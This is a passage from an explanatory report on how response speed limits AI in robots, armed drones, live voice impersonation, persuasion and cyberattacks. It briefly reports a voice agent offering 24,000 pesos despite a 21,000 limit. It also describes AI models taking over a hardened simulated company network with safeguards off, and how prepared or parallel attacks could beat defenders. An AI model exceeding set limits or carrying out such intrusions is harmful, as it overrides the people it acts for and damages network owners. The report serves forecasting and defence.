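The speech results are still less biased than most collections of success stories, because DARPA set its targets in advance and NIST tested slow and fast systems side by side, regardless of which did better. But the programme had conditions that favoured progress, including steady funding, a clear measure of accuracy and large amounts of new training data. Tasks without these conditions may take longer.

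Researchers could reduce the bias by listing slow successes when they occur and retesting all of them later. Aggarwal and Welleck's games would make a good starting list, since GPT-6 Astra solved most of them only when the games paused. Retesting every game each year would show how many become solvable without pauses and how long that takes, and would also record those that do not.

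## Robots and drones that cannot wait for a data centre

A robot's motors need new commands many times per second, but a large AI model in a data centre may take most of a second to choose one. In 2023, the largest robot model that Google DeepMind tested issued one to three commands per second. Two years later, the on-board models in humanoid robots from the company Figure issued 200 per second. The large models in such systems had become only slightly faster, but engineers had reorganised the work so that the large model no longer chose each movement.

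### RT-2 and its one to three commands per second

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that answer questions about images and trained them to write robot movements as text. Each command is a string of eight numbers: one for whether the task is finished, six for how the robot's hand should move and turn, and one for the gripper. A model that turns images and instructions into movements is called a vision-language-action model.

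This approach let the robot use knowledge from the web. When the task called for an improvised hammer, RT-2 identified a rock as suitable. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the journalist Lee (2026) calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the 2020 language model that could do many kinds of task without special training.

The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights, far too many to run on the robot's own computer or a desktop machine. It ran on several of Google's chips in a data centre, and the robot sent it images over the network. A version with 5 billion weights produced about five commands per second. This fits Erdil's square-root rule, under which a model 11 times smaller should run about 3.3 times faster.

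People decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about ten times per second, according to *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by an employee of 1X, a robot maker that would benefit from faster models. Robot arms often need commands even more frequently. A forecaster in 2023 who wanted 50 commands per second from the largest RT-2 model would have calculated that it had to run 17 to 50 times faster, and might have expected to wait many years for the hardware.

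### Predicting a run of actions

π0, a model that the company Physical Intelligence published in 2024, has about 3 billion weights and controls robots at 50 commands per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives its computing time as 76 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 gaming card, before any network delay. If π0 had to compute each command separately, it would be almost four times too slow.

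π0 avoids this by predicting a run of future commands at once, which roboticists call an action chunk. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, used a successor, π0.5, that predicts 50 commands, enough for one second of movement. The robot carries out about half of them before it switches to a new run. The model therefore has half a second to finish its work instead of 20 milliseconds, and 76 milliseconds is fast enough.

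The drawback is that the robot reacts late to surprises. If a cup slips just after the model receives its camera images, the robot continues with a plan based on the cup's old position. *FASTER* (2026) points out that work on real-time robot models has concentrated on smooth movement and often neglected this reaction time.

Suppose the model receives new sensor data every 500 milliseconds and needs 120 milliseconds to produce a plan. In the worst case, the robot reacts 620 milliseconds after an event. Doubling the model's speed would shorten this only to 560 milliseconds. Giving the model new data as soon as it finished each plan would shorten it to 240 milliseconds, without making the model any faster.

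### Computing the next run while the robot moves

The simplest way to use action chunks is to stop the robot while the model computes the next one. If the robot moves for 500 milliseconds and then waits for 90, it stands still about 15% of the time. Another 200 milliseconds of delay would raise that to 37%. The pauses also make the robot move differently from the demonstrations it learned from, which can cause mistakes.

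The model can start planning the next set of movements before the arm finishes the current set, but the two plans may follow different paths. The old plan might take the arm over an obstacle while the new one takes it underneath. Switching between them halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging them can send it towards the obstacle.

Black and colleagues solved this with a method they call real-time chunking. It works as follows:

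1. The software estimates how many commands the robot will carry out before the new run is ready. With a delay of 120 milliseconds and 20 milliseconds per command, the number is six.
2. It fixes the first six commands of the new run at their old values, because the robot will carry them out anyway.
3. The model fills in the rest of the run from the latest camera images. Where the two runs overlap, the old plan still influences the new one, but less and less for commands further in the future.
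4. The robot switches to the new run at the seventh command.

Image software uses a similar technique, called inpainting, to fill a hole in a photograph so that it matches the surroundings. The method needs no new training, but it works only up to a certain delay. If *H* is the number of commands in a run, *s* the number the robot carries out before the model starts the next run, and *d* the delay counted in commands, then:

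*d* ≤ *s* ≤ *H* − *d*

The delay can therefore be at most half the length of the run, or half a second for a one-second run. GPT-6 Astra takes about three seconds to begin an answer even at low effort, so real-time chunking would not let it control such a robot directly.

### The delay experiment

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots. The six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, sorting out and folding crumpled laundry, and putting dishes in a sink. The model ran on an RTX 4090 in a workstation in the same building as the robots. It needed 97 milliseconds with real-time chunking and 76 without it. The researchers then added 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay to imitate a larger model or a distant data centre. The 480 trials took 28 hours of robot time.

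With real-time chunking, the added delay did not reduce throughput, which is the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Robots that stopped to wait for each model run became steadily slower as the delay grew. Two versions that averaged old and new plans could not run with the added delay because the arms shook enough to trigger the robots' safety stop.

Real-time chunking still helped after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the other robots' times, because robots using it made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries. Its final score was much higher on the candle task, the only one the robot could not retry.

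On the mobile robots, a full cycle took 139 milliseconds, of which the model took 97, the network 21, and image resizing and other steps 21. Even if the model had taken no time, the cycle would have been only about 3.3 times faster.

The result is weaker evidence for tasks in which things other than the robot move. A shirt or a plate stays where it is while the robot computes, so a plan based on an image from 300 milliseconds ago is usually still right. Black and colleagues say that walking on legs is more demanding, and they tested it only in simulation. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) reports that on a set of simulated tasks, real-time chunking and two related methods that build it into training performed substantially worse when the delay was high.

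Other developers have adopted the general approach of computing each run of actions while the robot carries out the previous one. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), an openly released model, does this in 80 milliseconds on an RTX 4090. The large robot models compared in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so most of them still depend on some version of this approach.

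### A slow planner and a fast controller

Another solution is to divide the work between two models. Figure's *Helix*, from 2025, has a planner with 7 billion weights that uses camera images and the instruction to update its plan seven to nine times per second. The planner sends each plan, as a list of numbers rather than text, to a controller with 80 million weights. The controller uses the latest plan and the camera images to issue 200 commands per second, about 25 per plan update. Both models run on the robot, each on its own low-power chip.

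Because the controller receives the camera images directly, it can adjust the grip on a moving object without waiting for the planner. But the plan it works from is always slightly out of date, so Figure trained it with the same time lag. Schneider and colleagues' game-playing models also benefited from learning in real time. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) also separates a slow model from a fast one, and lets the fast one use only plans that the slow one has finished.

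| System | Weights in the large model | Where it ran | Updates per second from the large model | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (2023) | 55 billion | data centre | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| RT-2, smaller version (2023) | 5 billion | data centre | about 5 | about 5 |
| π0.5 with real-time chunking (2025) | about 3 billion | nearby workstation | about 2 | 50 |
| Helix (2025) | 7 billion | robot | 7–9 | 200 |

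Between the smaller RT-2 and Helix, the rate of commands rose 40-fold, but the large model's rate less than doubled. Faster computing therefore explains only a small part of the gain, although moving a model of that size from a data centre to low-power chips on a robot was real progress in hardware and software. A forecaster who waited for a model 17 to 50 times faster would have missed the change.

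Newer systems add more layers. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, with only 10 million weights, that keeps the robot balanced and issues 1,000 commands per second. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. With it, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, walking across a kitchen as part of the task.

The large parts of Physical Intelligence's latest published model are still slow. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 5 billion weights that computes a sequence of actions in 38 to 127 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre chip. A second model, with 14 billion weights, generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, such as a fridge with its door open. Each set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s. The second model would have to be more than 60 times faster to produce a new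 set every 20 milliseconds.

The robot keeps moving while the system prepares the next pictures. The system draws new ones every four seconds, so just before a replacement arrives, the robot is working towards a goal based on what the cameras saw more than five seconds earlier. This is good enough for folding laundry. The model folded shirts successfully 80% of the time on a type of robot for which it had no folding data. Experienced human operators controlling the same robot remotely succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts. The delay would matter more if a child ran into the room and the robot needed a new plan instead of a quick stop.

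### What a robot gives up by working alone

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced three Google models: a reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes, a model that controls whole humanoids, and a smaller model, On-Device 2, that runs locally on robots that have to work without a network.

The local model has improved quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports tests on two robots that were new to the model. With the most training data, the success rate rose from the previous version's 33.3% to 75.6% on one robot, and from 6.7% to 53.3% on the other. Google DeepMind also warns that the model does poorly on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. A robot that runs its model locally therefore still loses some of the general ability that made RT-2 interesting.

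Many robots can keep using models that run in a data centre. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its newest models as a service over the internet (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Most of the applications the company presented, at sites from Japan to Switzerland, used models in a data centre, though some customers had network problems. For a robot that packs boxes in a warehouse with good internet, an occasional pause is only a nuisance, and access to the best model may be worth it.

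Speed is also no longer the only obstacle in homes. Figure tested its latest model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes the robot had never seen, IT之家 reported in *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026). Pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised the success rate from 8% to 56% without any change to the model's design. The gain therefore came from what the model had learned, and a forecast based on control rates alone would not have predicted it.

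### Armed drones when the radio link fails

Unlike a warehouse robot, a drone in flight cannot stop and wait when its connection is bad, and in war the enemy tries to break that connection. Human pilots steer most of the small attack drones in Ukraine by watching live video sent over a radio link. Jamming can cut this link, and so can hills and buildings when the drone flies low near its target. The network delay in the response-time sum then has no upper limit, so a faster model in a data centre would not help, and the attack fails unless the drone can carry on by itself.

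Developers have responded mainly with narrow target tracking. The pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks the target's appearance across camera images and steers towards it for the last part of the flight. Image-recognition software could do something similar long before chatbots, and the task needs no understanding of language or the wider situation. The software also cannot assess whether the pilot chose a lawful target or whether civilians have since arrived.

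Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate comes from wartime experience, not a controlled test, and the gain must depend on how heavily the enemy jams signals. Bondar also found that a human still made the important decisions and that Ukraine was far from using fully autonomous weapons in regular combat.

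Claims about drones that choose their own targets are harder to check. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself using a commercial NVIDIA computer. Ukraine is a party to the war, so it may not be an impartial source. Even if the claim is true, recognising the shape of a vehicle is much easier than reasoning about a battle.

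Weight, power and cost limit what a drone can carry. An H100, the kind of chip that runs π0.7, draws up to 700 watts, while the computer on a small drone must run on a few per cent of that. Every gram of computer or battery also shortens the flight or reduces the load. Drones face the same memory limits that slow down language models on phones, so developers use small models that do one job.

Supply matters because an attack drone usually destroys its computer along with itself. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company Auterion would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so there would be enough kits for less than 1% of them. An AI capability can therefore run fast enough on a drone and still be rare at the front because chips are too scarce or too expensive.

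Armies can also keep the human pilot despite jamming. Both sides fly drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it solves much of the same problem without AI. Autonomous drones will therefore not necessarily spread as fast as jamming does.

### Drone racing

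Drone races offer a cleaner comparison of human and machine speed than war does. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel reported in Nature that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift did all its computing on board, and its best time was about half a second faster than the best human time.

Swift divides the work much as Helix does, but without a general model at the top. One network finds the gates in the camera image, and other software combines this with motion-sensor data to estimate where the drone is. Another network, with two layers of 128 units, then sets the thrust and turning rates. It has a little over 20,000 weights, hundreds of times fewer than the balance controller in Helix 02, and learned by trial and error in a simulator in less than an hour on one workstation.

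Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take about 220 on average. A three-lap race lasted about 17.5 seconds. In the three seconds that GPT-6 Astra takes to begin an answer at low effort, a drone at that pace would fly about half a lap.

The races also showed how narrow this ability is. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift for one course, which it knew in advance, and did not train it to recover after a crash. The human pilots could carry on after a collision if their drones still worked, and could cope better with changes in lighting, which can confuse a system trained on images of the same hall.

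Some of these restrictions have since loosened. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, on a course the organisers had designed. It used a single forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres per hour, but it could still only race.

A forecast about robots and drones needs separate dates for controllers trained on one task and general models that can take on new ones. In drone racing, a controller trained only to race beat human champions in June 2022, about a year before Google DeepMind published RT-2, a general model whose largest version sent its robot only one to three commands per second. When people can define a task precisely and simulate it with little compute, a controller trained for that task may arrive years before any general model can respond fast enough.

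## Live impersonation and persuasion by voice and video

A caller expects an answer within a fraction of a second, but most AI voice systems in 2026 take between one and four seconds. Fraudsters were still able to impersonate people on live calls by 2024 because a person can do the talking while software changes only the voice or face. This takes much less computing than having an AI hold the conversation.

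### How long people wait for an answer

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed responses to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found that they began after 208 milliseconds on average. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which summarises the results, gives a range from 7 milliseconds for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. *Human turn-taking development* mentions a later study of 24 languages with an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

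People usually need longer than that to produce a single word. In laboratory tests, they take 600 milliseconds or more to name a picture, so in conversation they probably start planning a reply while the other person is still speaking. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* warns that the comparison is inexact, partly because many quick turns start with a filler that needs little planning.

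People also accept longer gaps than they usually leave. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) aims for a response in less than a second, because longer pauses begin to feel disruptive. Recognising the words and detecting that the caller has finished take 150 to 300 milliseconds of that second, and producing the first sound takes another 100 to 200, which leaves the language model about half a second to produce its first token. Earlier research cited in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI agents became noticeably worse when delays exceeded four seconds.

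How quickly an AI must respond depends on the purpose of the call. Someone booking a table may not mind a two-second pause, but the same pause could make an AI posing as someone's daughter or boss sound suspicious.

### Chains of models and direct speech models

Developers can build a voice agent as a chain of programs. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. Another program detects when the caller has finished speaking. The steps can overlap, but each one can add delay.

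A direct speech model takes in and produces sound directly. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, can also listen while it speaks. OpenAI made it available to other developers in September, including for telephone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

Measured delays vary widely for both designs. The table also includes results from a technical tutorial, *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), and two systems, *Voice-Light* (2026) and *Conversation Coach* (2026).

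| Test | Chain | Direct model | Delay measured up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* | 0.76 s | 0.70 s | first audio |
| *Voice-Light* | 0.76 s | not tested | first audio leaving the server |
| *Conversation Coach* | 4.2 s | 1.4 s | first audio, timed at the server |
| Popoca Moran and colleagues | 2.6 s and 3.1 s | 2.4 s | reply reaching the listener |

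The slowest chain took more than five times as long as the fastest, so design alone is a poor guide to speed. Speed also varied among the three consumer apps that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed for *TASTE2* in March 2026, before GPT-Live came out. ChatGPT Voice took 1.4 seconds on average, Grok 2.3 and Gemini Live 4.0, with only five measurements of each.

Popoca Moran and colleagues' figures are the closest to what a caller would experience. In 77 calls per system, a program played recordings of a truck operator negotiating a price in Spanish and timed the replies at the listener's end. OpenAI had published a delay of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, but the listener waited 2.4 seconds. The model did start answering after about 0.8 seconds, according to its timestamps. The network and OpenAI's service added almost 1.4 seconds, and getting the sound from the computer to the listener added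 the rest.

Even if the model had started its answer instantly, the listener would have waited about 1.5 seconds. Getting the delay below one second therefore requires changes to the service around the model. Using a tool, for example to check a price, added about a second in all three systems.

GPT-Live had a clearer advantage in listening. The chains got about 13% of the spoken amounts wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-Live. In a separate test, the caller said things like "ok" while the agent was talking. The chains treated this as acceptance and registered a deal in 5 of 30 calls, while GPT-Live did so in none of 15.

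### Thinking while someone is talking

Speech is slow, which gives a model time to think. At three words per second, a 20-word sentence lasts almost seven seconds. In that time, GPT-6 Astra can generate about 310 tokens at its standard speed and 2,000 on the Ultrafast tier. One opening sentence could therefore cover the six seconds Astra needs at medium reasoning effort, but not the 37 it needs at high effort.

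Developers use this time in several ways. GPT-Live passes hard questions to a larger model and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that OpenAI loads the conversation into the larger model in advance so that it can start on a question sooner. They also warn that the voice model can't hide an arbitrarily slow response. *Mind-Paced Speaking* (2025) has one model reason while another speaks. In *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026), a single model does both, reasoning while its previous words are still playing. The system in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) makes short progress remarks, such as restating the task.

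An agent that starts speaking before it has finished processing may say something it should not. GPT-Live started speaking before it had the result in 65% of the replies that depended on a price or compensation check. In one of Popoca Moran and colleagues' calls, it offered 24,000 pesos when its limit was 21,000.

The model can also start thinking before the caller has finished. In September 2026, Li and Shi tested this in *Never Stop Thinking* with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model they did not retrain. Whenever the speech recogniser had new words, a short program interrupted the model's reasoning, added the words, and let the model continue. If a caller mentioned the weather in Denver early in a long question, the model could look up the forecast while the caller was still talking.

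They measured the delay in 20 episodes with a working recogniser, language model and synthesiser:

| Task | Episodes | Average delay, waiting for the caller | Average delay, thinking while listening | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather requests | 8 | 5.3 s | 2.7 s | 49% |
| Calculations | 12 | 28.3 s | 23.9 s | 15% |
| All | 20 | 19.1 s | 15.4 s | 19% |

The method cut the delay by about half when the important word came early, but by a much smaller share when the caller gave the numbers near the end. The reduction is progress, but a delay of 15 seconds is still far too long for conversation.

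The evidence has limits besides the small sample. Li and Shi recorded how long each step took and calculated how much of the reasoning would have fitted into the time the caller was speaking, instead of running each conversation twice. They assumed that the model could use 70% of the caller's speaking time.

Reasoning before a question is finished can also lead to mistakes. In a pilot with ten mathematics problems, the model got six right this way and nine right when it waited for the full question, gave a quick first reply and kept reasoning in the background. In tests of two smaller models, the second method shortened the wait for a first response by about two thirds, though that response may only be provisional.

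### When live impersonation became usable in fraud

Replacing a face or changing a voice on a live call is a narrow task, like racing a drone. At 25 frames per second, the software has to process a video frame every 40 milliseconds, but neither task requires it to understand the conversation. Small specialised models could therefore do both long before a general model could hold a convincing conversation.

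In June 2022, the FBI warned that people were using deepfakes in video interviews for remote jobs. The deepfakes had visible faults, such as lip movements that did not match the sound. In April 2024, Wired reported that romance scammers were using face replacement on live video calls. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about $46 million. When victims asked for a video call, the group used deepfakes to appear as attractive women.

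These victims had never met the person they thought they were seeing. Imitating someone the victim knows is harder, but this also happened in 2024. In September, US senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. The Senate's security office said the caller looked and sounded as Kuleba had in earlier meetings. Cardin became suspicious because the questions were politically loaded and out of character.

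Tests also show that live voice imitation was practical by 2025. That year, the security company NCC Group reported that its system changed a speaker's voice on an ordinary laptop with a delay of about half a second. Its staff used it to deceive employees of organisations that had agreed to be tested.

Fraudsters could therefore use live face replacement by early 2024 and imitate a particular person live by later that year. The true dates may be earlier, since victims do not always notice or report a fake.

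### Whether speed was the main obstacle

The best-known deepfake fraud did not need a fast system. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with what looked like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, and it involved little interaction with the employee. In May 2025, the FBI warned about criminals posing as senior US officials in text and recorded voice messages, which also don't have to be generated at the speed of conversation.

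Voice quality was also less of an obstacle by then, at least for short recordings. In a 2025 study in Scientific Reports, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

It is harder for an AI to sound human through a whole conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, asked 397 people to judge recorded conversations with nine speech systems from 2025. They evened out the pauses so that slow replies would not reveal the systems. Listeners judged the systems human only 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English. The systems made sense and remembered what had been said, but their rhythm, emotion and manner sounded artificial. However, the listeners knew to listen for machines, and fraud victims usually don't.

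Fraudsters also need information about the person they imitate, which a faster system would not give them. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, including the southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

Many frauds work without AI because a believable story and people willing to commit fraud are enough. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged 25 Canadians with taking more than $21 million from older Americans by pretending to be relatives in trouble. The FBI recorded losses of about $2.8 billion in 2024 from fraud that relies mainly on fake or hijacked business email.

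Speed was therefore probably not the main obstacle to live impersonation by human fraudsters after 2024. It matters more for calls that an AI conducts alone, because these could let a few people run thousands of conversations at once. The voice part of GPT-Live costs five cents per minute, so a ten-minute call would cost 50 cents plus the charge for the larger model behind it. At that price, providers' monitoring and conversation quality may limit automated fraud more than the remaining delay of about two seconds.

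### AI against expert persuaders

AI's results in persuasion look even stronger, but they come from written chats. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy before and after chatting with an AI or a human, without telling them which it was. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to research the issues and could win cash prizes. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters.

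In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy chats, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Speed was part of AI's advantage in writing. The AI sent an average of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write messages about as long as the debaters', its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

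The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much either contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI won mainly by giving more information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the debaters did as well as the restricted AI with only four or five claims per conversation, a figure inferred from the reported increase after training.

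In speech, AI would lose much of its advantage in word count. At three words per second, an average AI message would take 98 seconds to say, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. The debaters could say their 54 words in 18 seconds, instead of the 95 they needed to type them. Faster serving would shorten the pause before an AI speaks but would not let the listener take in more words per minute.

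AI might still be more persuasive by voice, because it could choose better arguments or stay patient for longer. A fair test would need live spoken conversations in which researchers vary reply delay and reply length separately. Until someone runs one, results from written conversations are weak evidence about phone calls.

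## Which stages of a cyberattack depend on speed

Attackers who break into a computer network have to be quick only at certain stages, unlike an AI on a phone call, which has to answer quickly throughout. They can search for software flaws for months on their own machines, where no defender can see them. Once they are inside someone else's network, they have to reach their goal before the defenders notice and lock them out. A slow AI model may therefore already be useful for finding flaws, even if a good security team could still stop it inside a network.

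### The stages of an intrusion

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cyber services, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the objective. The table below combines some of these stages and adds the work on software flaws that often comes first.

| Stage | What limits the attacker's time | How much speed matters |
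|---|---|---|
| Finding an unknown flaw in software | Someone else may find and fix it | Little |
| Using a flaw that is already public | Owners install the patch | A lot, over hours to weeks |
| Gathering information about the target | Usually nothing | Little |
| Getting in | Defenders may notice the attempts | Little, unless the flaw is public |
| Gaining wider access and spreading | Defenders detect the intrusion and respond | A lot, over minutes to days |
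| Reaching the objective | The same response | Depends on the objective |

Criminals locking a company's files need to finish before anyone shuts them out, but spies who want to read a ministry's email for a year may deliberately move slowly, because a burst of activity is easier to notice.

The search for unknown flaws depends mainly on skill and budget. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that checks AI models for security risks, describes a set of tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither solved any challenges at the top level, Elite. Running a model faster would let an attacker examine more software per day, but so would running more copies at the standard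 speed.

### How long the defenders have

The best-known measure of how fast attackers spread is CrowdStrike's "breakout time", which runs from an attacker's first access to the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike reported that the average for criminal groups fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells software for detecting intrusions and profits when customers worry about fast attacks. The average also leaves out intruders who never got beyond the first machine, so it may make attackers look faster than they typically are.

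Defenders often take much longer to notice. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reported a median of 14 days between intrusion and detection for 2025. The deadline therefore varies widely between victims. An AI agent that needs 15 hours to take over a network is fast enough against an organisation that takes two weeks to notice, but too slow against one that responds within an hour.

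The race to install patches is harder to summarise in one number. Mandiant's average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, five days in 2023 and about minus seven days in 2025. The average can be negative because attackers use many flaws before a patch exists, and owners could not have prevented those first attacks by patching quickly.

Mandiant's figures for 2023 cover 41 flaws that attackers first used after a patch was available. Attackers used 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Verizon, which also sells security services, reported in 2025 that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices that connect their networks to the internet. They fully fixed only 54% of these flaws during the year.

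The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, wrote in a 2025 assessment that system owners already faced a race to fix known flaws, and that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days. On 1 December 2026 it advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch in hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

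### A network with nobody watching

The NCSC gave that advice because of a test by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network (a cyber range) that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
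|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | never solved | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the figures for time and cost. OpenAI released the two models only about two months apart, and the newer one was 2.8 times faster. Its fastest run took about five hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

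The range's machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack, so a model that took 42 hours did as well as one that took five. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is strong evidence that the models have the skill, but it doesn't show whether they could finish before a good security team stopped them.

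It is also unclear how much faster the models would need to be. They spent much of the 15.4 hours on research: forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. An attacker who had done some of that work beforehand would need less time inside the network, just as GPT-6.1 Sol's written instructions helped a faster model play games live. The speed-up needed for a prepared attack could therefore be much smaller than an estimate based on all 15.4 hours.

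### Larger budgets and slower clocks

Evaluators usually give an agent a fixed token budget for each task. In 2026, AISI raised this budget step by step for frontier models on tasks in cybersecurity, programming, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how often the models succeeded at each budget, how reliably and efficiently they did so, and how difficult the tasks they completed were.

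On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, success rates rose steadily as the token limit increased. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. The Last Ones, an earlier and easier cyber range than Zero Energy, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI expressed the size of the effect as an 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

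| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

A budget 20 times larger thus raised the frontier's time horizon about sevenfold. At the average price per token in GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy, the smaller budget would cost about $6 per task and the larger one about $115, so an attacker pursuing a valuable target would be unlikely to stop at the smaller budget.

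The token limit also affects forecasts. AISI had estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months when models were limited to 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. If the whole trend were that much steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

More tokens do not help on every task. On the healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of individual tasks, so the overall trend may not hold for a particular task.

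A larger budget lets an agent do more work, but it doesn't give the agent more time before its surroundings change, as a slower environment would. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success in a one-hour attempt. If an attacker runs ten independent attempts at once, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The cost rises tenfold, but the result still arrives within an hour. If the task instead takes ten hours because each step depends on the previous one, spending ten times as much on parallel attempts doesn't help meet a one-hour deadline. The agent has to run ten times faster, or the defender has to take ten times longer to respond.

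Extra attempts are also less useful on a real network than in a test. AISI can restart a task after each failure, but ten simultaneous attempts on a real network may alert the defenders, who can then block all of them.

Dividing a token budget by the output speed doesn't show how long a run takes. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, or about 1,300 per second. At GPT-6 Astra's standard speed of 47 tokens per second, writing that many would take 18 days. Most of the tokens were therefore probably text that the model read, such as the record of its earlier steps. A chip can process text much faster than it can write it.

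AISI's budget study measures when an ability comes within a given budget, but provides little information about when it becomes fast enough. A forecaster needs both results, because a test that stops too early can make a capable model look incapable, and nobody would then ask how much faster it needs to be.

### Tests against active defenders

Well before Zero Energy, Mahmoud Ghanem, who designed cyber ranges at AISI, explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the usual hacking puzzles represent defensive monitoring poorly. A few researchers have since added AI defenders that work during the attack.

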